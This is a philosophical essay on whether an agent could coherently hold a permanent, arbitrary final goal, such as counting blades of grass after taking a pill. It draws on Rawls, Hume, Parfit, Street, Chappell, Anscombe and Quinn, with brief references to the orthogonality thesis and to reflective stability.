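# Can an Agent Coherently Imagine Its Own Final Goals Fixed for Good on an Arbitrary Target?

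## What does the thought experiment ask us to imagine?

People want some things as means to others and some things for their own sake. Philosophers have long disputed whether reason has any authority over what a person wants for its own sake. Writers on both sides test their views on invented characters whose deepest desire has no point. The best known is a man who counts blades of grass, whom Rawls (1999) described in *A Theory of Justice* while defending a definition of a person's good. Writers on artificial agents later used the example of a machine that wants only paperclips, often to support Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

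In the thought experiment, you swallow a pill that makes counting blades of grass your only final goal for the rest of your life. Your memory, intelligence and knowledge of the world stay the same, and no later experience or argument brings your old wants back. We call the person who has swallowed the pill the counter. The pill makes the case easier to examine than if we imagined someone who was always eccentric, because we can compare an ordinary person before the change with the counter after it.

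### What the pill changes

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake (some writers say "terminal value" or "final end"). An instrumental goal is something she wants because she expects it to lead to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a person whose sister has pneumonia. He wants her to survive for its own sake, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe that it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her.

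Yudkowsky then puts the distinction into a small piece of decision theory. Each possible outcome O has a utility U(O), a number for how much the agent wants it, and each action A gives each outcome some probability P(O | A). The expected utility of an action is the sum over all outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death utility 0. If penicillin gives her a 0.9 chance of living and doing nothing gives her a 0.3 chance, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the brother gives her the drug. The utilities represent the agent's final goals. Instrumental goals depend on the probabilities, so they change whenever the agent's beliefs about causes and effects change.

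In these terms, the pill changes the utilities but not the probabilities. If the brother had taken it, he would still know that penicillin triples his sister's chances of survival. But her living and her dying would both have a utility of 0, so he would give her the drug only if her survival meant that more grass got counted.

The counter therefore still eats, sleeps, earns money and stays out of prison, because she could count very little grass in jail and none if she were dead. People commonly make the mistake of picturing her starving on a lawn because she no longer cares about food. Yudkowsky remarks on the same mistake about agents with other single goals, who people suppose will not eat unless eating is also a final goal. The counter's goal is to count the blades, not to enjoy counting them, though people commonly picture her doing it for pleasure. Rawls's man does enjoy his counting,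 but the pill is not said to make counting enjoyable. She would turn down a drug that gave her the false impression of having counted a million blades.

Her goal is arbitrary, meaning that neither she nor anyone else can give a further reason for it. A botanist who counts blades of grass to learn how fast a meadow recovers from drought has a reason, and so does an insomniac who counts them to fall asleep. The counter has none, and she is not making a mistake that someone could correct. J. P. Griffin, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), imagines a grass counter who accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and who makes no logical error. Griffin doubts that success would improve this man's life, but he allows that the desire might well survive criticism by facts and logic.

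The pill fixes a goal permanently, so that nothing the agent later experiences or works out changes it. Ordinary commitments are open to revision. Someone who has resolved to finish a degree does not reconsider every morning, but she would if her child fell ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, says that people treat their plans as "defeasibly fixed".

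Coherence is consistency and mutual support among an agent's goals, beliefs and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the standard case of incoherence, in which a person intends an end, believes that she will reach it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. Suppose the counter intends to finish the park lawn before the mowers arrive at eight, believes that she will manage it only if she resolves tonight to get up at five, and makes no such resolution. She can restore coherence by resolving to get up or by letting that lawn go, but the pill prevents her from doing so by giving up her final goal of counting. Coherence by itself puts very little restriction on which goals an agent may have. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour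 is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

An agent endorses a goal if, after thought, she approves of having it. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't has a desire that he does not endorse. A goal is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it after examining it by her own standards. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, gives a version for agents that can rewrite themselves or build successors. Such an agent is stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. The human equivalent is to offer the grass counter an antidote, a second pill that restores her old wants. She will see that taking it means less grass counted, so by the only standard she has, she should decline.

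Yudkowsky distinguishes this from reflective consistency, a weaker property that requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself. A grass-counter who is content with a thousand blades a day would approve of becoming someone with the same target. But she might equally approve of becoming someone who wants to count as many blades as possible, since that person would also reach a thousand. Her modest target is therefore not stable, even though her interest in grass is.

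A goal can also be fixed without being reflectively stable. A pill, for example, might hold in place a goal that its owner would discard if she could. Reflective stability doesn't guarantee that a goal is fixed either, because a blow to the head can remove a goal that its owner would never have given up.

### Four separate questions

"Could you imagine wanting only that?" is the natural thing to ask about the pill, and it can mean at least four things.

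(a) Can we describe an agent with this goal without contradicting ourselves?

(b) Can I imagine being that agent from the inside, living its life from its own point of view?

(c) Would I now choose to become it?

(d) Would it, once made, go on endorsing its goal?

Most people would refuse the pill if offered it for nothing, because of what they care about now, such as a sister or a half-finished book. Their answer to (c) is therefore no. Their refusal doesn't show that the counter is impossible, since they had to understand the description to know what they were turning down. It also doesn't show that the counter would regret the change, because the horror someone feels beforehand comes from the wants that the pill removes.

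The answer to (c) changes when a kidnapper will release a woman's children only if she swallows the pill. Many parents in her place would swallow it, because they need only know that their children would go free. Some of them could not imagine at all what the life afterwards would be like from within, so they would answer no to (b) and yes to (c). The case also shows that a person can have an excellent reason to acquire an arbitrary goal. Her children's release gives the woman a reason to take the pill, but not a reason to count grass ten years later.

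A weaker pill would make counting the taker's strongest want but leave her other wants in place. This agent is easy to describe, and people with compulsions may feel that they know her from their own experience. She might well count all day and hate it, in which case the answer to (d) is no. The full-strength pill prevents this by leaving her no other wants on which to base an objection. It is harder to say whether having no objection amounts to endorsement. Approval after thought seems to require more than not taking the antidote, and someone could hold that the counter keeps her goal for life without ever endorsing it.

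Question (a) is whether the description of the counter is consistent, and we can consistently describe an incoherent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome: a man in a burning hotel intends to live, knows that he can escape only through the window, and sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. His attitudes clash, but the story about him is consistent. A contradiction in the description of the counter would be far more serious, because there would then be no counter for anyone to become, and (c) and (d) would lapse along with (a).

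### Can reason object to the goal?

Those who find nothing irrational in the counter usually start from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason only discovers how ideas relate and what causes what, and that these discoveries move nobody who is indifferent to both the causes and the effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt; the arithmetic alone would not move him to act. Hume adds that a passion, like thirst or being more than five feet tall, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or contradict the truth. We may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end, and even then the fault lies in the belief. This is why he notoriously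 says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The counter makes neither mistake, since the grass exists and her method works. But Hume's view does not commend her either, because where no false belief is involved, the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion.

Present-day "Humeans" often hold a different view from Hume's, as the pill case shows. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the desire-based theory, a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present desires as a whole. Taking the pill for nothing in return would wreck almost everything she wants, so on this theory she ought not to take it. Hume cannot make this objection, because he says that choosing one's own total ruin is not contrary to reason. Scholars dispute how far he meant to go. Some read him as a sceptic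 about all practical reason. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, reports that many have tried to find in his work a positive account of which final ends are rational, because the view usually named after him counts some plainly irresponsible or unstable behaviour as rational.

The opposing view is that some ends are in themselves contrary to reason. Parfit (2001) holds that facts give us reasons for caring as well as for believing and acting. On a view like his, facts about a sister's life can give us reason for concern, much as fingerprints on a gun give us reason for a belief about who held it, but no fact about lawns gives us reason to care about the total number of blades. Yehezkel (2017), in *A Defence of a Rationalist Conception of Practical Reason*, likewise argues that we can use reason to approve or reject final ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one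 argument for this side, which is that if an end is worth nothing, the fact that something is necessary for it shouldn't give anyone a reason to do that thing. Otherwise we could create reasons simply by adopting ends. The pill would be a very clear case, since a minute after swallowing it you would have a reason to buy a magnifying glass. A Humean can answer that tastes create reasons this way all the time, since someone who likes dancing has a reason to go to the dance that someone who detests it lacks. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the dancer gets some enjoyment from the evening, while the person who takes the pill gets nothing beyond the count.

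The two camps also disagree about how strange the grass counter is. A strict Humean thinks that every chain of reasons ends in wants that no reason supports. On this view, love for one's sister is as arbitrary, by the definition given above, as counting grass, and the pill only exchanges a common arbitrary goal for a rare one. Parfit's side thinks that there are reasons to love one's sister, and that the pill replaces this love with a goal that no reason supports.

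### Permanence and arbitrariness

A different pill might make a mother's love for her daughter permanent. She can give many reasons why her daughter matters, and she might gladly take it. If she hesitates, it is because the effect is permanent. One of Rawls's principles of rational choice is postponement, which means that, other things equal, we should keep several options open if we may later want one of them and do not yet know which. For the same reason, he expects a sensible plan of life to be less specific about later years. Anyone who fixes a goal, however admirable, goes against this advice because she is betting that nothing she learns later should change her mind.

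Arbitrary goals that aren't permanent are even more familiar. A man counts the lampposts on his walk home, for no reason that anyone could give, and forgets about it when it rains. He is easy to imagine. His other goals limit how much he can lose to the habit, and he can stop. But he can't say what the counting is for. He therefore couldn't work out from the counting itself how much of his life it deserves, though this hardly matters when he is only counting lampposts.

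The grass pill would make counting grass a permanent and arbitrary goal, and also the taker's *only* final goal. Losing every other final goal may account for more of the revulsion than the permanence or the arbitrariness. Someone who had to count grass for ten minutes every morning until she died, but kept her friends and her work, would have a permanent and arbitrary goal and a fairly normal life.

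For someone deciding whether to take the pill, the goal's permanence and arbitrariness make each other worse. The mother who fixes her love can justify it by things about her daughter that she expects to last, but someone who takes the grass pill commits just as permanently without any such reason. Once she has taken it, however, the goal's arbitrariness may help it last. A campaigner can lose his reasons for pursuing a cause if he discovers that it does harm. The grass counter has no reasons for her goal, so no discovery about grass could undermine it in this way.

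## Can an agent with an arbitrary final goal be coherent?

Question (a) was whether we can describe an agent with an arbitrary final goal without contradicting ourselves. Philosophers have mostly tried to answer it by describing such an agent in detail and looking for a contradiction. The agents they describe have had their strange goals all their lives, so the examples don't need a pill to produce those goals.

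### The man who enjoys only counting

Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas, such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and has unusual skills, since he makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

Rawls has already committed himself to a way of determining what is good for this man. He defines a person's good by the plan of life that the person would choose with "full deliberative rationality", that is, if he foresaw the future accurately and imagined it adequately. The choice is hypothetical, so someone who never plans anything may, with great luck, live exactly as he would have chosen to. Rawls calls the definition purely formal because it gives a procedure for identifying a person's good without listing anything, such as friendship or knowledge, that the good must contain.

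Suppose the man considers the lives open to him, which could include taking a university post, marrying, or learning the cello. He foresees accurately how each life would feel, and counting is the only thing that would please him in any of them. He chooses the plan that gives him the most grass to count and only as much mathematics as he needs to pay the rent. Rawls writes that his definition "forces us to admit" that counting grass is this man's good, which suggests that he was somewhat inclined towards the opposite answer. He could have reached that answer by adding a list of worthwhile activities to the definition, but the definition would then no longer have been formal.

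Rawls explains why the man seems so odd with what he calls the Aristotelian Principle. It says that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as they become more proficient or as the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. Rawls arranges activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some more. A person who takes up an activity tends to move up its chain until the strain of learning outweighs the extra enjoyment, or until he would rather spend the time on another chain. This is why most of us tie our shoes in the plain way, though a prisoner with little else to do might invent elaborate ways.

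The principle doesn't favour any particular activity, so it doesn't rule out enjoying counting blades of grass. A person could begin with square lawns, go on to irregular ones, and learn to keep his place in a high wind, and we would recognise him as a hobbyist. Rawls's man is odd because he is already high on a different chain of activities, solving hard mathematical problems, yet enjoys only counting blades of grass.

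But the principle gives us reason only to be surprised. Rawls presents it as a tendency in human psychology, one that other inclinations can override and that natural selection might explain. If it were part of what it means to have aims at all, a man who enjoyed only counting would be as impossible as a married bachelor. Because it is a generalisation about human beings, it can have exceptions, and he is one. Rawls includes the case to make this point, and says that his definition of a person's good would still be satisfactory if the Aristotelian Principle failed altogether.

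Rawls draws his conclusion only if the man by nature enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and if there is no feasible way to alter his condition. If we met a man who counted grass, we would first try other explanations, for instance that he acquired an aversion to company early in life and counts to avoid dealing with people. He would then have a further reason for counting, so his goal would not be arbitrary.

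The second condition matters because this man counts because he enjoys it. If a doctor could teach him to enjoy music and company as well, he would have more pleasure, and after full deliberation he might well choose the treatment. The counter who swallowed the pill would refuse it, just as she would refuse the antidote. Rawls's case therefore shows that someone can coherently enjoy something very odd, but it gives less support to the idea that someone could coherently want to count while getting nothing from it.

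### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit says that nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or for hating the sound of squeaking chalk, even if they don't mind other, very similar squeaks. Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who, for no reason at all, wants there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. Presumably he wouldn't call Rawls's man who counts blades of grass irrational either. But he thinks it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. His clearest examples of irrational concern are people's attitudes to their future pains and pleasures.

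His main example is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. The man cares equally about all parts of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. But beforehand he would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday.

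Parfit rules out the mistakes that might explain this choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no theory that makes Tuesdays special. He can say only that he prefers the agony because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit replies that this is no reason.

Two further characters help show what Parfit objects to. One man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. The other gives generously to the victims of any fire or flood within a mile of his home but will not help people a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he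 cares much less about the more distant victims, not as a policy to limit his spending.

Each man cares about something, such as pain, but cares less about some instances of it because of where or when they occur, even though they are just as bad as the others. Parfit says that the property each man goes by is "purely positional" and draws an arbitrary line. All three men are invented, but Parfit thinks they exaggerate common patterns. Many people put off an ordeal even when they know waiting will make it worse. Parfit (1995), in *Interview Derek Parfit*, says that the delay won't make the ordeal any less painful when it comes, or any less ours.

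This objection may not apply to the grass counter. The Tuesday man already cares about pain, so we can point to Wednesday's pain and ask him what the difference is. The grass counter doesn't care about plants in general, so she isn't making an exception of clover. If we ask why she counts grass and ignores clover, she can say that she never cared about clover, and nothing else in her outlook gives us a way to challenge that. Parfit would have to object on the other ground, that a total number of blades is in no respect worth wanting.

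Parfit also does not say that the Tuesday man is impossible. He expects us to understand the description and to find the man irrational. By "irrational" he means only "open to rational criticism", which comes in degrees. Bostrom later discussed the same case while defending the orthogonality thesis.

### Two ways of imagining him

Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She is a constructivist about reasons, so she thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, describes her test for whether someone really has a reason. We set aside that person's judgment that they have it and ask whether the judgment follows from all their other judgments about their reasons, without counting anyone else's.

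On this view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. Suppose the counter judges that she has conclusive reason to count the grass on a hotel roof, which can only be reached by a service staircase. She then has a reason to take the staircase, even if she has never heard of it and would say that stairs don't matter to her. If she knew it was the only way up and still said she had no reason at all to take it, Street would say she had never really judged that she had conclusive reason to count the grass there.

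Street's view implies that if the Tuesday man's judgments are coherent, he has no reason to avoid agony on a Tuesday, which most people find absurd. According to Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she replies that this seems less absurd when we imagine the man in vivid detail. We then have to decide what happens to him when Tuesday comes, and she distinguishes two answers.

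On one reading, his preferences change at midnight. All through Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, and on Tuesday he cares about it as much as anyone would. Suppose his operation is booked for Wednesday, when it would cause 2 units of pain, and that having it on Tuesday would cause 10. On Monday he counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and the Wednesday pain as 2, so he pays the hospital £5 to move the operation to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he compares 10 with 2 and pays another £5 to move it back, which leaves him £10 poorer with his original appointment.

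If he sees this coming, he will spend Monday making sure that his Tuesday self cannot cancel. Street describes the different stages of such a man as effectively at war with each other, and Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. The man's wants are consistent at any one moment but conflict over the week. Rawls says that a person should act so that he need never blame himself later, and that the person at one time must not be able to complain about what the person at another time did. The man violates this principle, because his Tuesday self has a great deal to complain about.

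Street cannot use this principle against the man unless he accepts it himself. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, places her among the philosophers who think future agony gives you no reason to act now unless you now care about it. David Sobel also bases reasons on what people want, but he holds that if you will later have a reason to get something, you already have a reason to help yourself get it. On this view, the man will have a reason on Tuesday to be out of pain, so on Monday he has a reason to leave the appointment where it is.

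Shemmer thinks Sobel's principle is too demanding. He imagines expecting to lose all his intellectual interests and live for accumulating wealth, a life that doesn't attract him now, and he doubts that he must start working towards that fortune today. Similarly, if you knew that someone would force the grass pill on you next year, Sobel's principle would give you a reason to start collecting magnifying glasses now.

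On Street's other reading, the man's preferences never change. He doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, and this is as true on the Tuesday itself as it is before and after. We can write his view of a week as

V = −Σ w(d) × p(d)

where p(d) is the amount of pain on day d and w(d) is how much he cares about it. For him w(d) is 0 on Tuesdays and 1 on every other day. He values the Tuesday operation at 0 and the Wednesday one at −2 whenever anybody asks him, so he never pays to move an appointment back. Nothing in his plans conflicts with anything else in them.

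Street calls this man Indy and supplies the detail that she thinks Parfit left out. Indy goes through a psychological cycle, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels detached from any pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. He stays calm and does not suffer from the pain in the ordinary way. Indy no longer seems mad, because he knows this calm is coming when he books the operation for a Tuesday, and he looks back on it afterwards without regret.

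Her paper's subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics" and "the contingency of what matters". If reasons come only from what an agent already values, then someone who reasons without a mistake from Indy's values will conclude that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter for him. We start from other values and conclude that it does matter for us, and neither of us has overlooked anything. On this view, what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts with, and the grass counter would be another coherent eccentric.

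### The choice between two days

Chappell objects that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, so he has no Tuesday suffering to be indifferent to. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that he had stopped minding his pain, and only then infer that it must be Tuesday. His preference for Tuesday operations is therefore quite ordinary. He schedules pain for days when it won't make him suffer, as any of us would if we had such days.

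Chappell proposes a third reading to recover the case that Parfit wanted. The man's psychology is the same every day, and he is indifferent to pain on *Tuesday*, under that description. If he wrongly believes that today is Wednesday, pain feels as agonising to him as ever. Chappell then offers him a choice involving an experience machine, a device that can give a person any experience from the inside (Robert Nozick introduced the idea in 1974 to argue against hedonism). The man can wait until Tuesday and have the machine give him the complete experience of intense suffering, and it may first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. Or he can wait until Wednesday and have the machine give him moderate suffering.

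If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, so Street has defended someone other than Parfit's man. Parfit's man really is indifferent to future Tuesdays and will choose the intense suffering. If Indy does the same, his calm can no longer make the choice look reasonable, because this time he won't be calm.

Street could say that Indy would choose the moderate suffering and that this doesn't weaken her argument. She could argue that Indy is what we get when we try to imagine Tuesday indifference as a life somebody leads, and that people condemned Parfit's man only because they had never imagined him properly. I don't think this works, because Parfit stated that his man cares about pain in the normal way when Tuesday comes. Indy doesn't, so Street has both added to the case and changed one of its stated facts.

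She does better if she lets the man choose the intense suffering. Inside the machine he will desperately want the pain to stop, but only because he falsely believes that it is Wednesday. Even Hume allowed us to call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. The man can therefore discount the wish in advance. This is a horrible way to treat one's own agony, but it doesn't contradict anything else he thinks. Chappell himself claims only that the indifference seems "(intuitively) as irrational as ever", and hasn't found an inconsistency in it.

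Without the deception about the date, however, the case may be contradictory. The man would know that it is Tuesday, be in complete agony, and have no wish of any kind for it to end. Shemmer reports that on Sobel's view, agony is by definition a state that one dislikes, and disliking it is a kind of desire. If Sobel is right, nobody could fit this description, which may be why Chappell has the machine deceive the man. Street can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing dislike of a sensation from a wish about whether one goes on disliking it. The man would hate what he feels but have no preference about whether he goes on hating it. It is hard to say whether anyone could be like that, and the answer depends more on what agony is than on whether a goal can be arbitrary. The goal of counting grass has no similar problem, because a blade of grass is the same thing whether or not anybody cares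 about it.

I think Chappell is right about what made Indy look sane, and I think his point doesn't affect whether the Tuesday man is coherent. But Street can no longer rely on vivid detail to make her conclusion easier to accept. She has to say outright that a person could have no reason to avoid a day of agony.

### The coherent Caligula

In a 1999 article on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard raised the nastier case of an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor famous for his cruelty. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* summarises the objection, this Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and it seems a constructivist must agree. The paper also considers someone who doesn't judge that she has any reason to save a drowning child, though she would sacrifice nothing by doing so. It is unclear how a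 constructivist could say that she has one.

Caligula tortures for fun, so like Rawls's man he gets something out of it. But we can imagine an emperor who wants other people's pain to be as great as possible and is bored by their screams. His motivation would have the same structure as that of the counter who swallowed the pill. He would investigate which tortures work, pay his staff on time and get up early, all in order to cause more pain.

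Most people who hear about Caligula take him as a reason to reject constructivism, but the objection works only if he is coherent. If his values contained a hidden contradiction, Street could say that he has no reason to torture anyone. Her critics therefore need the answer to question (a) to be yes as much as she does, though they disagree with her about what follows from it.

Korsgaard, a Kantian, has argued, roughly, that anyone who acts for reasons must value his own humanity, and cannot consistently do so without valuing other people's. If that is right, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he acts, and so does the grass counter, who would let her sister die if it didn't affect the count. The difficult step is from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Caligula can say that he values his own because it is his, or because he is needed to direct the torturers, and it is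 hard to see which of his other judgments this conflicts with.

Rawls excludes Caligula's plan for a different reason. In his full theory, a rational plan of life must be consistent with the principles of justice, which rules out a plan of torture however well its parts fit together. His "evil man" loves injustice for its own sake and delights in humiliating the people under him. Rawls treats this character as possible and intelligible, and objects to his injustice. The same restriction allows the grass counter to carry on, provided he doesn't trespass on other people's lawns.

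### What coherence excludes

On an account like Street's, an agent is incoherent if she judges that something is a reason and also that it isn't, or if she judges that she must do something but denies that she has any reason to take the only means she knows of. She is also incoherent if she holds that only facts of one kind can give her a reason and then cites a fact of another kind as a reason. For example, someone who counts blades of grass would be incoherent if he said that only the number of blades matters and then skipped a lawn because it was ugly. If we also require coherence over time, the man who pays twice to keep the same appointment is incoherent too.

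None of these failures depends on what the goal is, and an agent with only one final goal has fewer ways to go wrong. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone in a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Street would say that she has made neither judgment. It seems to follow that she has no reason to choose either lunch, which the article presents as a serious problem for constructivism. People with many final goals constantly risk conflicts like this. When the grass counter has to choose between two equally good lawns, she can judge that either will do, so by this standard she may well be more coherent than most people.

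How much coherence demands also depends on who decides which judgments fit together. Sankaran discusses an objection by Dale Dorsey, who asks what makes it true that one of an agent's judgments supports another. If the answer is that her other judgments support this claim, we can ask what makes that true, and so on without end. Sankaran adds that if the agent settles the matter alone, she can never get it wrong. The counter could announce that looking at a lawn from a passing bus is a way of counting it, and nobody could correct her. He proposes instead that the shared practice of her community fixes what her judgments commit her to. She could then be wrong, by the ordinary standards of counting, about whether she had counted a lawn. This settles when she has reached her goal, but it gives her no further reason to have it.

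These characters may still seem coherent only because we fill in details of our own. A commenter on Chappell's post agreed with him that the man on the third reading is irrational, but admitted to "mentally filling in" variables that the story leaves open. Rawls expects us to do the same with the grass counter, since he says we would first suppose that the man is avoiding people. Street made the Tuesday man easier to accept by giving him days on which pain doesn't make him suffer. In both cases the added detail gives the man a further reason for what he does, so he is no longer an example of an arbitrary concern.

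The same thing happens with the counter who swallowed the pill. If we imagine that the rows of grass soothe her, she counts for the sake of calm, and if we imagine that she is proud of her running total, she counts for the sake of the achievement. But many other details give her no further reason to count. She might set her alarm for five, mark her place with string, prefer dry mornings because wet blades stick together, and have taken a job at a golf course. We can keep adding details like these without running into a contradiction, and we still won't have said what she sees in counting. This would be a gap in our description only if, as some philosophers think, a person cannot want a thing without seeing some good in it.

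## Is it intelligible to want something one sees no point in?

The best-known modern argument that nobody can want a thing without seeing some good in it comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe suggests that anyone who thinks people can want just anything should tell somebody that he wants a saucer of mud. He will probably be asked what for, and should then reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it.

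Anscombe expects the listener to guess what the man sees in the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. Each guess supplies what she calls a desirability characterisation, a description that makes the thing seem worth having. If the man rejects every guess and says he need not describe the mud as desirable, since philosophers have taught that people can want anything, Anscombe calls his answer "fair nonsense".

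Most wants meet Anscombe's demand easily. We ask a woman why she is filling a saucer with mud, and she says that she is making a poultice. We ask what the poultice is for, and she says that it will ease her gout. It would be silly to ask what she wants less pain for. *Desirability Characterisations*, by Gosling, explains Anscombe's claim as being that such an answer makes further questions pointless or impossible. The woman may be wrong about gout. In a passage quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, Anscombe allows that people can be mistaken about whether a thing has some good feature, but she insists that the feature "must really be one of the many forms of good". The answer doesn't have to be morally acceptable either. One of her examples is a man who says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. We no longer need to ask what he sees in it, but we can still attack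 his reasoning.

The grass counter cannot meet even this demand, since she has no further reason for counting. Anscombe's account therefore seems to imply that she doesn't want to count grass, even if she spends all day counting it.

Earlier in the book, however, Anscombe discusses a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. Asked why, he says "for no particular reason". People often say this about doodling, and nobody is puzzled. Anscombe thinks it makes no sense coming from this man, but by this she means that we cannot understand him, not that language excludes his words. If we treat the counter in the same way, the fact that she can offer no desirability characterisation explains why we can't understand her, but it isn't evidence that she can't exist.

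Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, accuses Anscombe of confusing a want that baffles us with a want that we cannot identify. He traces part of the confusion to grammar. A man who says he wants a fish means that he wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is on a river bank with a rod. We supply the verb without noticing, because we know what people usually do with fish. Saucers of mud have no usual purpose, so "I want a saucer of mud" leaves us unsure what the speaker is after. Once he says that he wants someone to bring him one and put it in his hands, we understand what he wants, and that is why it baffles us.

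The counter's goal is clear in this sense. She wants to count as many blades as she can before she dies, and we could check her progress. But someone on Anscombe's side can reply that a state isn't a want merely because we know what would satisfy it. We know what would satisfy a thermostat set to 18 degrees, but few people think it wants anything.

### The man who turns on radios

In his 1993 essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to try to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, the news, or anything else. Quinn accepts that this disposition may causally explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but he cannot see how it gives the man even a weak reason to do so.

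Quinn was arguing against philosophers who think that desires are what make actions reasonable, and that a desire is only a disposition to act. If they were right, the man's disposition would make it reasonable for him to turn on radios. Quinn concluded that a desire can justify an action only if the desire includes some evaluation of the thing desired.

He relies on the reader's reaction to the case. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, share that reaction but also argue for it. They stipulate that the man acts intentionally. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. Suppose he asks himself why he is doing this. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy turning the knob, and nobody benefits. He could work out by watching himself that he is disposed to turn on radios,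 but this is not a point in favour of turning them on.

Smithies and Weiss hold that a person has a reason, in the sense that bears on whether she is acting rationally, only if she could rationally conclude by reflection alone that she has it. The radio man could not conclude this, so on their view he has no reason to turn on radios. They also hold that every genuine desire gives its owner some reason, so they infer that he doesn't want to turn on radios.

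Smithies and Weiss think he lacks feeling. Someone who wants to see a friend tends to feel attracted to the prospect of seeing her. This attraction is different from enjoyment, since someone can feel drawn back to a bag of stale crisps without enjoying them. So although the grass pill doesn't make counting enjoyable, it might make the counter feel drawn to an uncounted lawn. If it does, they would say that she wants to count and has some reason to. If she feels nothing and just finds herself counting, they would say that she has neither the desire nor a reason.

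On their account, the full-strength pill must also remove every feeling of attraction or aversion that has nothing to do with the count. A counter who still hated backache for its own sake would have a second final goal, and her aversion would give her a reason to stop stooping.

Anscombe would still ask the woman who feels drawn to the lawn what she sees in it. Smithies and Weiss leave open whether a feeling of attraction represents its object as good, so their account doesn't supply an answer.

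Lenman thinks Quinn chose the wrong kind of example, because nobody can learn what reasons are by studying one isolated desire. He imagines a different man, who expects music to give him pleasure, doesn't want to look back on a joyless life, and knows that other people don't much like those who never have any fun. Turning on the radio now makes sense for this man, and Lenman has explained why using only more desires and some beliefs about how to satisfy them.

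This answer to Quinn works for ordinary people but not for the counter, because the pill removes her other desires. Lenman allows that a creature might have a single desire, to go on eating plankton, but he doubts that it would ever form the concept of a reason. The counter formed that concept before she took the pill, and she still uses it when she sets her alarm or carries string. Anscombe argues that there would be no such thing as intentional action if the only answer to "Why?" were "for no particular reason". The counter can give a reason for each thing she does, but not for wanting the grass counted.

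Quinn's case therefore gives us reason to doubt that anything justifies the counter's counting, but not that she could exist. His example is a man who turns on radios, and nothing in his argument suggests that such a man couldn't exist. Quinn also hasn't shown that the man is irrational, at least as long as the man gives up nothing he cares about to turn on radios. The same is true of the counter, who gives up nothing she cares about by counting.

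### Seeing some good in it

Philosophers call the general thesis behind Anscombe's argument "the guise of the good". Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, finds it, or something close to it, in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Kant, Anscombe and Donald Davidson. According to Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, its supporters and critics disagree about whether it concerns actions, intentions, reasons or desires. The version that matters for the counter is the one about desires, that to want something is to see it as good in some way. The philosopher Alex Gregory distinguishes this from a similar thesis, the guise of reasons, which is that we want to do only what we believe we have reason to do.

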